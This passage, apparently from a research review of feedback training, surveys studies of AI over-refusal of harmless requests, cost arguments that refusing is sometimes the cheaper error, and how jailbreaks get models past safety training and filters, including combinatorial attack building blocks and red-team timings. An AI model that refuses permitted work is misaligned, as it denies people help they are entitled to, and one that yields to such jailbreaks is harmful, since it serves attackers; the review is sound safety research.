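As a side effect of the reweighting, the Gemma reward model's accuracy collapsed on safety-related prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small group of training comparisons. A more detailed set of targets reduced style bias by less. Refusals tend to be short, so a reward model that has learned to penalise long answers may start to favour refusals. If that happened here, correcting for padding would encourage over-refusal.

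Developers can easily miss such effects if they measure length bias across all prompts together, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested the fitted length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts on one of the two test sets, however, the four newer reward models all ended up penalising length, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

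They recommend testing a repair on at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. They include sycophancy partly because of a study of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle reward sycophancy. The trivia experiment showed no significant change in sycophancy, but it did show confident errors replacing padding. That is worse than exchanging one visible flaw for another, because any reader can see padding but a confident error looks like a good answer until somebody checks the facts.

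## Experiments on the refusal of harmless requests

An assistant that refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" makes the same mistake as the one that refused to help kill a Linux process. Inattentive raters probably don't cause these refusals, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave needless refusals lower ratings. Researchers have tested other explanations by changing one part of a model's training at a time and counting how many harmless requests it then refuses.

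### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Some use a word with two meanings, as the Python question does, while others mention violence in a video game or ask for private details of a fictional character. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts that differ as little as possible from the safe prompts, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". Without these, a model that obeyed every request would get a perfect score.

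Three of the researchers labelled the answers as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Two of them labelled each answer, and they agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every model. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. A Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

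The researchers chose the prompts behind these figures to provoke wrongful refusals. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, even when trained on all of the company's safety data.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated the 80,000 prompts in *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each into five that should sound dangerous but be safe. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that passed the vote but that at least three leading models refused.

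Many of these prompts are hard to recognize as harmless at a glance. One asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area, safely and legally, for a demonstration. When Cui and colleagues had human workers label prompts, the workers did worse than the researchers, probably because the workers lacked specialist knowledge. Refusing such a prompt may be a mistake, but it is not an easily detected flaw.

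Some of the prompts may really be harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the vote passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. That would be about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. They say the true share was lower. But models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so any that passed the vote would tend to end up in the hard subset.

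Later researchers have trimmed both benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI dropped 52 XSTest prompts that fell outside their content policy. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), judges disagree on XSTest mainly over a narrow range of safe but sensitive prompts. A model's score therefore depends on how many of these borderline prompts a test includes.

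*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest to 12 types of prompt and marked the words in each prompt that might set off a refusal. The resulting benchmark, XSB, has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. The four models tested fully or partially refused between 3.9% (DeepSeek-R1) and about 27% (Qwen2-VL, which also handles images) of the safe prompts. None refused to define a dangerous term, but Qwen2-VL fully refused nearly half of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as Harry Potter's social security number.

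A companion test groups 600 prompts into 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course, with 20 consecutive prompts in each. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time. However, many of the prompts are safe only within their scenario, and after the first turn the model received just the new prompt and up to four of its own recent answers. If those answers did not mention the scenario, refusing could be sensible.

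Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Programs that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" are cheap to run but make mistakes. One classed an answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer opened with condolences. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, compared with 21% when a judge assessed the answers. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Phrase matching underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusal rate, at 7% compared with the judge's 11.5%, because its refusals sounded conversational.

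A separate input filter accounted for 74% of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts, so most of that score doesn't measure how feedback training shaped the model. In the same tests, current models themselves refused under 3% of XSTest prompts but 15–45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set.

A classifier that checks answers for harm cannot detect over-refusal because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a needless refusal is safe content. A developer who tracked only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

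### What harmful and harmless requests have in common

Röttger and colleagues suspected that models had learned to react to words such as "kill" instead of the whole request. They could not check the training data because the developers had not published it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by doing the safety training themselves.

Most of what a harmful request contains is harmless. One training example asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm and keep everything else, which left a question about how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. They call such a question a refusal trigger, and kept it only if GPT-4o would answer it.

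They then trained a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with 20% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 80% on answering harmless ones, it refused 71%.

To see what the model was reacting to, the researchers reworded the triggers. Paraphrases that kept the same objects and actions hardly reduced refusals, and the model still refused 70.6% of requests. The rate fell to 64% when the paraphrases could drop one object or action, and to 45% when they could drop any number. The model therefore seems to have reacted to the subject of a request as well as to particular words, although the paraphrases probably kept many of the same nouns. In a related test on Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused produced internal activity closer to that of the triggers than the prompts it answered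 did.

### The mix of safety data

Llama 2 falsely refused more ordinary and borderline prompts as Meta added safety data to its training, which suggested that too much of this data was a cause. The model had particular trouble with safe prompts that contained words such as "bomb". For Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers. It also found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one to be about as safe, so small models may face a worse trade-off between safety and false refusals.

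The balance between refusals and answers also matters during reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues varied the proportion of prompts that a model should refuse rather than answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

But adding just any harmless examples is not enough. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers. The table shows the results for their Llama 3 model.

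| Harmless data used in safety training | Everyday prompts refused | School maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 prompts built from triggers | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

With the general instructions, the model learned to refuse almost every school maths problem. The much smaller matched set nearly eliminated these refusals, but the model still refused everyday prompts far more often than it originally had, and it failed to refuse more harmful requests. Less closely matched prompts made it more cautious again. With rewordings that could drop one object or action, it refused 55% of everyday prompts and failed to refuse only 3.5% of harmful ones.

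The pattern also appeared when the same model was trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based score. With the matched prompts, refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98% to 57%, while failures to refuse harmful prompts rose from 8% to 25%. All these rates were measured by phrase matching, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors in phrase matching are very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on maths problems.

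### Stock refusals

The wording of refusals in training examples also affects how broadly a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small base models on 1,024 ordinary questions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. A typical refusal opened with a stock statement such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" and then explained why. They compared these full refusals with versions that kept only the statement or only the explanation.

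After training on full refusals, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 48% after training on only the refusal statements and 71% after training on only the explanations. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The model answered the most safe prompts, 80%, when the explanations named the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior".

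A fixed opening seems to cause many of the unnecessary refusals, perhaps because it gives the model an easy response to attach to a few suspicious cues. The refusing words themselves were not the main cause. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of safe prompts. Rotating among 15 different refusal statements raised the figure to 55%.

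To test that, they added the stock statement only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal", it fell from 64% to 52%. The evidence for other words is weaker. The share for "kill" fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50. The share for "money" fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they added the statement to refusals of requests containing any of the other words.

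Kim and Kim trained their model only by imitation, with no raters or reward model. Their experiment therefore shows how a model could already be prone to over-refusal when feedback training begins.

### Comparisons that raters never made

Mu and colleagues describe a case from feedback training itself. Annotators with months of experience on similar work collected four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The instructions required the four answers to be varied but did not specify how often the answers to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only about a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their answers, and the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

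The resulting assistant had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the team's test set. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the imbalance led the reward model to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

This happened because the reward model's training data contained too few of these refusals with low scores. It could have happened even if the annotators neither liked the refusals nor overlooked them. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In a later human evaluation, the assistant trained on the corrected data answered 85% of harmless prompts and produced no unsafe content.

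Vague instructions can also affect annotators' scores. In another of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues argue that annotators fall back on personal biases when instructions are unclear, and that this can make a model too cautious. The hotline example supports the claim about biases but is not a case of over-refusal. Anthropic's 2022 data, in which crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, is a closer example, although the prompts there were harmful.

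The team's alternative, rule-based rewards, relies less on comparisons. Researchers break a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer is judgmental", and an AI grader estimates the probability, φ, that each is true. The total reward is

reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The weights w depend on whether the assistant should answer or refuse the prompt, and they come from example answers that the researchers ranked under their rules. The grader checks answers as the assistant produces them, so it can penalise a needless refusal even if no annotator compared such a refusal with a real answer. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

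This method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader was 94% accurate on the hand-labelled answers and the smallest 44%, and needless refusals were less common with larger graders. The method also suits faults that are simple to state. The paper describes needless refusal as "easily detectable bad behavior" and suggests that qualities such as the coherence of an essay would be harder to capture in rules.

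### When refusing is the cheaper error

A developer may knowingly accept that a model refuses too much. Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model much safer, since a needless refusal is unhelpful but does not obviously cause harm. For instance, refusing to describe a massacre for a television show might prevent an easy jailbreak.

Suppose that a needless refusal costs 1 and a harmful answer costs c. If a share p of the people who send a particular request intend harm, answering costs p × c on average and refusing costs 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when

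p > 1 / (1 + c)

If c is 100, the threshold is just under 1%. A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods might exceed it, because thieves could ask the same thing. The Python question would not, because the answer can't be used to hurt anyone.

However, developers usually cannot decide each request separately and instead choose between trained models that make different mistakes. The next table applies the error rates from Mu and colleagues' human evaluation to 1,000 prompts, 800 harmless and 200 harmful, roughly the mix in that evaluation. The penalties for mistakes are invented.

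| Training | Needless refusals | Unsafe answers | Total cost if c = 1 | If c = 3 | If c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 15 | 64 | 79 | 207 | 655 |
| Human safety data added | 122 | 0 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 24 | 27 | 51 | 105 | 294 |

The most cautious model is the best choice if a harmful answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful, and all the unsafe answers come from harmful prompts, this threshold rises to about 44 times. Two developers with the same results could therefore reasonably choose different models, depending on their users and on how serious the possible harm is.

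A developer can also design the reward to penalize harmful answers more than needless refusals. In one version of the rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand. An ideal answer scored 1, an unacceptable but harmless one −1/3, and one with forbidden content −1. A needless refusal would be in the middle group and score 4/3 less than an ideal answer, while a harmful answer would score 2 less. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones. This is only weak evidence that the unequal penalties were the cause, because the experiment did not include a version with equal penalties.

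It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model's needless refusals were a developer's choice or an accident. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between how often a model refused toxic prompts and how often it refused safe ones. Developers who wanted safer models apparently had to accept more needless refusals, but the size of this tradeoff varied. Adding an instruction to be safe as well as helpful raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 points on safe ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

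A developer who accepts over-refusal may also be choosing only among models that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In that case, the refusal to kill a Python process is an unwanted side effect of the choice, and a better training method could remove it without reducing safety.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train models on harmless prompts that seem toxic. *FalseReject* (2025) supplies 16,000 such prompts in 44 categories, with answers that explain the context. In tests, 29 leading models often refused these prompts. Fine-tuning on the data substantially reduced needless refusals in models that answer without reasoning first, without damaging their general language ability. For reasoning models, the paper reports a large gain in safety.

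Reasoning before answering should help a model avoid refusing harmless requests, because it can first work out what a word like "kill" means in context. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) tested this idea by training 15 models, from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, to reflect on safety before answering. But a model that reasons about the user's intent can still be sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to consult written safety policies as it reasoned, was asked in two different ways for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

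That example comes from Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, who changed what OpenAI rewards. Older safety training had taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the prompt. The newer method judges the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.1, while a full answer to a harmless question can get a reward of 1. If full details would be dangerous, giving them gets a reward of 0, but a general answer that leaves them out and scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. A bare refusal is then rarely the best option. The method still depends on an accurate safety score, because if the grader mistakes a harmless answer for a dangerous one, refusing again gets the higher reward.

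OpenAI compared a model trained with the new method to one that was meant to differ only in this part of its training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method gave a small but significant gain in helpfulness on harmless prompts. The gain on malicious prompts was much larger, more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered safe alternatives. The comparison is therefore fairly modest evidence that the method remedies the refusal of harmless requests.

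Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help, but considered these additional failures likely to be less serious. The results suggest that some of the old model's refusals were not necessary for safety.

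Other remedies do not retrain the model. Yuan, Nie and colleagues told models to ignore the suspicious word, rephrased the prompt, or shifted the model's attention away from that word. These methods made Llama models answer more of the safe prompts but could also weaken their protection against unsafe ones. Kim and Kim tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers. For the Llama model trained on full refusals, it raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 52%, compared with 71% from training on explanations alone. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found partial support for the idea that no single direction in a model's internal activity captures over-refusal across different tasks, which may explain why such adjustments fall short.

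### Which conditions fail

The causes break different conditions among the six that feedback training must meet to remove a visible flaw.

| Cause | Condition that fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few borderline harmless prompts, or too few refusals among the answers to them | A revealing case occurs in training | Strong, including a commercial developer's own failed run |
| Subject matter shared with harmful requests | The model learns the intended lesson | Strong for small models |
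| A fixed opening to refusals | The model learns the intended lesson | Good, but only from imitation |
| Vague instructions to raters | The rater marks the flaw down | Suggestive |
| Heavier penalties for harm than for needless refusal | The developer gives the flaw enough weight | Plausible, with no clean experiment |

The condition about learning originally concerned the reward model. In the experiments on shared subject matter and fixed openings, the assistant itself made the same kind of error by generalizing too broadly from correct examples.

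Each of these causes can produce refusals even when raters notice them and can judge them. OpenAI's first run is a clear counterexample to the strict reading of the verification claim, since one round of feedback training produced an assistant that refused every harmless test prompt. The run fits the reading about successive releases much better, because the team saw the fault as soon as it tested the assistant, traced it to the missing comparisons and largely corrected it in the next run.

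## Tests of compliance with plainly harmful requests

Obeying a plainly harmful request is the opposite error to over-refusal, and it is harder to excuse. No developer wants its assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas a developer may tolerate padding because users like it, or needless refusals because they seem the safer mistake. Hardly any rater with safety instructions would reward such an explanation, though LMArena visitors, who had no such instructions, preferred unsafe answers to refusals. Yet people have kept getting harmful answers by rewording requests that the model refuses when they ask plainly, which makes jailbreaks the hardest case for the verification claim.

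The new wording usually changes how the request looks or what situation it seems to come from, so it no longer resembles the harmful requests the model learned to refuse. A person can usually still see what the request is for, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) warn in *Jailbroken* that even sophisticated human labelers may struggle to evaluate some disguises without help. The flaw isn't easily detected if neither the request nor the answer is readable. If the answer is in plain language, though, a rater can reject it without understanding the request.

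Three of the six conditions for removing a visible flaw are therefore met: raters notice the harmful answer, they mark it down, and the developer cares about it. The failure must come from which prompts appear in training, what the model learns from them, or how strongly the training acts on the model.

### Judging an answer and foreseeing a prompt

Suppose a model obeys one in 1,000 disguised versions of a harmful request. A rater who reads its answers to 100 of them and judges every answer correctly has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker is more likely to find the flaw because they see more answers, even though the rater may be better at judging them.

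The earlier calculation about rare prompts assumed that they turn up by chance, but attackers look for them on purpose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, collected at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI mostly by adapting public methods. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A developer who paid raters to check a million combinations would cover less than 1% of them, and only for one harmful request.

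Developers don't need to cover every version of a harmful request in training, because a model that learns to refuse one version will usually refuse many others. The extent of this generalization matters much more than the quality of the raters' judgments.

The verification claim concerns answers that are hard to judge even when somebody looks at them, and a recipe for a nerve agent is easy to judge. A defender of the claim could reply that evaluators cannot check an answer they never see, but that would make every coverage failure a case of uncheckable output, including the needless refusals that were missing from OpenAI's comparisons.

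### Two explanations

Wei and colleagues offered the two explanations that most later work starts from. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own attack testing, which had informed the models' safety training. They judged the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a failure, accurate or not. GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed one of the 32 requests (3%) when asked plainly. The researchers got harmful answers to all 32 when they used attacks built on the two explanations.

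The first explanation is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the text a base model learns from. The model therefore understands some kinds of input that its safety training did not include, and it answers them as if it had no safety training.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand one kind of disguised harmful request, and 91% of its answers neither refused the request nor addressed it. The more capable GPT-4 could understand these requests but was not correspondingly more cautious, and it often complied.

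The second explanation, competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. When Wei and colleagues removed the conflict from such attacks but kept their general form, the attacks stopped working.

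The formula for ideal training shows how this could happen even with perfect raters. Suppose the scores favour refusal enough for training to multiply the odds of refusing by 1,000. If the starting model is equally likely to obey or refuse a plain request, the trained model obeys about 0.1% of the time. If a new wording makes the starting model 10,000 times as likely to obey as to refuse, the trained model obeys 91% of the time with the same scores.

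These numbers are invented, but the structure is close to the one Wei and colleagues describe. They point out that InstructGPT's training objective included a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a term for predicting ordinary text. Training therefore always balanced safety against these other terms.

The two explanations call for different repairs. Adding the missing cases to training should fix a coverage failure. If the objectives compete, new cases will help only if the penalty for obeying outweighs the effect of the request's wording. Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger solves neither problem and may worsen coverage failures by adding abilities that safety training doesn't address.

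Their evidence is indirect because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and described the causes as insufficiently understood. The explanations can also overlap, since a model may follow a competing instruction because its training contained too few examples of that conflict.

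### Adding the missing cases

Claude v1.3 provides an early test of the coverage explanation. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed against it, including some that worked on GPT-4. But an attacker who could choose among other methods succeeded on all 32 requests. Claude also refused a harmless role-play prompt included as a control, so the training carried over to harmless role play but not to harmful requests in other forms.

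Successive versions of xAI's Grok showed a similar pattern in 2026. Timm and colleagues had experts put together 500 combinations of known methods and tried them on Grok 4.3 and then Grok 4.5. The number that worked reliably for biological weapons fell from ten to none. In the other four areas, which included chemical weapons and hacking, the number stayed about the same or rose. The test doesn't show whether the protection on biological questions came from new training or a new filter, but that protection did not extend to the other areas.

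Timm and colleagues also adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. The adapted prompts, which changed the details but kept the underlying idea, defeated two of the four leading models they tested. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) investigates whether methods that a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

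In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw on the history of computer security to argue that a defender who patches each attack after it appears will keep losing as long as new attacks are easier to develop than new defences. One study they cite tried nine attacks against four defences and found the defences generally ineffective. They also note that for 22 months a single stock phrase could override the developer's standing instructions in OpenAI's models. The phrase was well known, so the flaw seems to have lasted more because it was slow or difficult to fix than because nobody foresaw the prompt.

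Adding cases to the training data therefore fixes those cases, which supports the coverage explanation. The fix generalizes to some extent to other wordings of the same idea, but much less reliably to different ideas. This is roughly the reverse of the problem with refusal triggers, where small models learned to refuse far more than their training examples justified. Safety training can leave a model refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects while still complying with harmful requests that take an unfamiliar form.

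### How long current systems hold out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks. These work repeatedly, across the many exchanges that someone planning serious harm would need. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker), distinguishes them from one-off lapses such as a toxic remark.

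AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new one.

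That fortyfold increase comes from one pair of models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Some other recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Even on a single model, AISI's experts needed much more time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests.

More capable models were hardly any safer. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into defences. This fits the coverage explanation, since a company that spends more will probably cover more cases, but it also means that part of the problem comes from companies' priorities.

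The 2026 results are just as uneven. In July, Timm and colleagues tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and the 500 combinations chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
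|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros are a real achievement, since these models resisted hundreds of combinations that worked on competing models, but the results don't prove that no combination would succeed. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or as many as 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations if the sample is representative. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

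Attacks of that kind remain effective. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A determined group could manage six hours of specialist work with little difficulty, though a casual user would struggle to.

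### The model and its filters

Most of these figures are for whole products, including the separate filters (classifiers) that can block a harmful answer the model itself would have given.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which let the company offer it to everybody, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The two share their feedback training, so any difference in whether they comply with a hacker's request comes from something else.

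When the first version of the safeguards flagged a request, an older model answered it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests were harmless. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The figure shows how well a developer can block a known attack, but it is little evidence of how well the developer can block a new one.

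Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on the company's standard tests of how the model handles harmful requests and related matters. The filtered product could therefore resist such jailbreaks even though the model's own behaviour had not improved consistently.

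Filters also help explain why protection is patchy. AISI notes that a monitoring model may cover only one kind of misuse. If the monitor is weaker than the model it guards, an attacker may also get past it by using a language or code it can't interpret. With open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, users can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

For the verification claim, the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cannot count as a success of feedback training, which may have contributed a great deal to them or very little. A fair test would run the same attacks on the same model with its filters on and off, then repeat them after training the model on the attacks that succeeded.

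### What jailbreaks show about alignment

Researchers broadly agree that jailbreaks exist but disagree about what they show. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that they were evidence that RLHF was working poorly, because users could get answers OpenAI had tried hard to prevent, using tricks that would not have worked on a person. He also cited an earlier project by Redwood Research, which trained a story-writing model to avoid violence and needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate. If each additional 6,000 examples halved the rate again, a thousandfold reduction would take about 60,000 examples, and the rate would still not be zero.

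Alexander expected OpenAI to get close to the usual standard of computer security, where only spies and a few obsessives can break in. Four years later, the best-defended products roughly meet that standard, partly because of filters, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not.

A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draws a stronger conclusion about requests that nobody could think acceptable. It argues that in these cases the model knows the answer is harmful, no rater ever rewarded such an answer, and the companies have every reason to fix the problem. It concludes that the training signal was correct, but the model learned some narrower habit that produces refusals on familiar prompts, not the rule against helping people do serious harm. The post calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model has learned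 a goal other than the one its training rewarded. It takes jailbreaks as evidence against the hope that capable models will pick up human values largely by default.

The first half of this argument is stronger. The experiments on Claude v1.3 suggest that the feedback was correct but the training failed to generalize, and this explanation requires no theory about the model's goals. The inference to inner misalignment also requires that the model know its answer is harmful while giving it. A model that condemns a request in plain English may not recognise the same request in an unfamiliar form. Asking the model, in that same form, whether the request is harmful would help show whether it failed to recognise the harm or was not motivated to refuse.

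Several replies to the post offer other explanations:

- Some jailbreaks deceive the model. They tell a false story in which answering would be the right thing to do, so the model may have sound values and poor judgment about whom to believe. Other commenters objected that many jailbreaks contain no false claim that would justify the answer.
- Some jailbreaks change the persona, the character whose words the model is producing. On this view the helpful assistant remains well behaved, but it is no longer the one answering. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that training had failed to make the assistant dominant enough.
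- Jailbreaks may be an ordinary lack of robustness, of the kind that lets small, carefully chosen changes fool other machine-learning systems. One commenter noted that paraphrasing a finely tuned jailbreak often weakens it considerably, which is hard to explain if the argument it makes is doing all the work.

These explanations probably apply to different jailbreaks. The first also limits what counts as an easily detected flaw. If the false story would fool a rater too, the request wasn't plainly harmful, and the case is closer to the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball.

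Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI systems are easy to control, object to the whole line of reasoning. In their view, a jailbreak is a way of controlling a model. The developer trains it to behave one way, a user words a prompt to make it behave another, and the model generally follows whichever influence came last. Pope compares people who blame the model to somebody who watches table tennis and decides that the balls naturally tend to turn round. One critic answered that the developer wanted a model that would refuse whatever the input, so a successful jailbreak shows that the developer failed to control it.

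Both points are sound because they address different questions. Belrose and Pope are right that a jailbroken model is following a person's instructions and not a plan of its own, which matters for fears of AI escaping human control. But the verification claim is about whether training produces the behaviour that evaluators rewarded, and the critic is right about that.

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that RLHF should instead be judged by how well it prevents accidental harms. They say it has very largely stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users, but nobody should expect it to stop an attacker with money or programming skill, who can remove the training from an open model. If they are right, the verification claim holds up reasonably well for ordinary use, where the prompts resemble those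 in training and people would quickly notice a harmful answer.

It does not cover attackers who have little skill or money, and nearly anyone can afford the $58 needed to break Grok 4.5. One reply to the LessWrong post points out that every password-protected system has an input that lets an intruder in, and that security depends on how hard that input is to find. By that measure, some developers have made their models much more secure since 2022 by searching for attacks, adding the results to training and putting filters around the model. None of this required raters to get better at recognising harmful answers, which they could do from the start.

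## Comparisons of models before and after feedback training

Raters can easily see that an assistant is wrong when it says "strawberry" has two r's. But marking that answer down every time might not eliminate the mistake, because training can only make good answers more common if the model sometimes produces them. Visible faults that come from a limit of ability are therefore not evidence against the verification claim, but faults that feedback training created, or could have removed and didn't, may be.

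### Five tests

Five questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. Does the base model make the same error? If not, later training probably introduced it.
2. Does the trained model recognise the error when somebody points it out? If so, it has knowledge that it failed to use.
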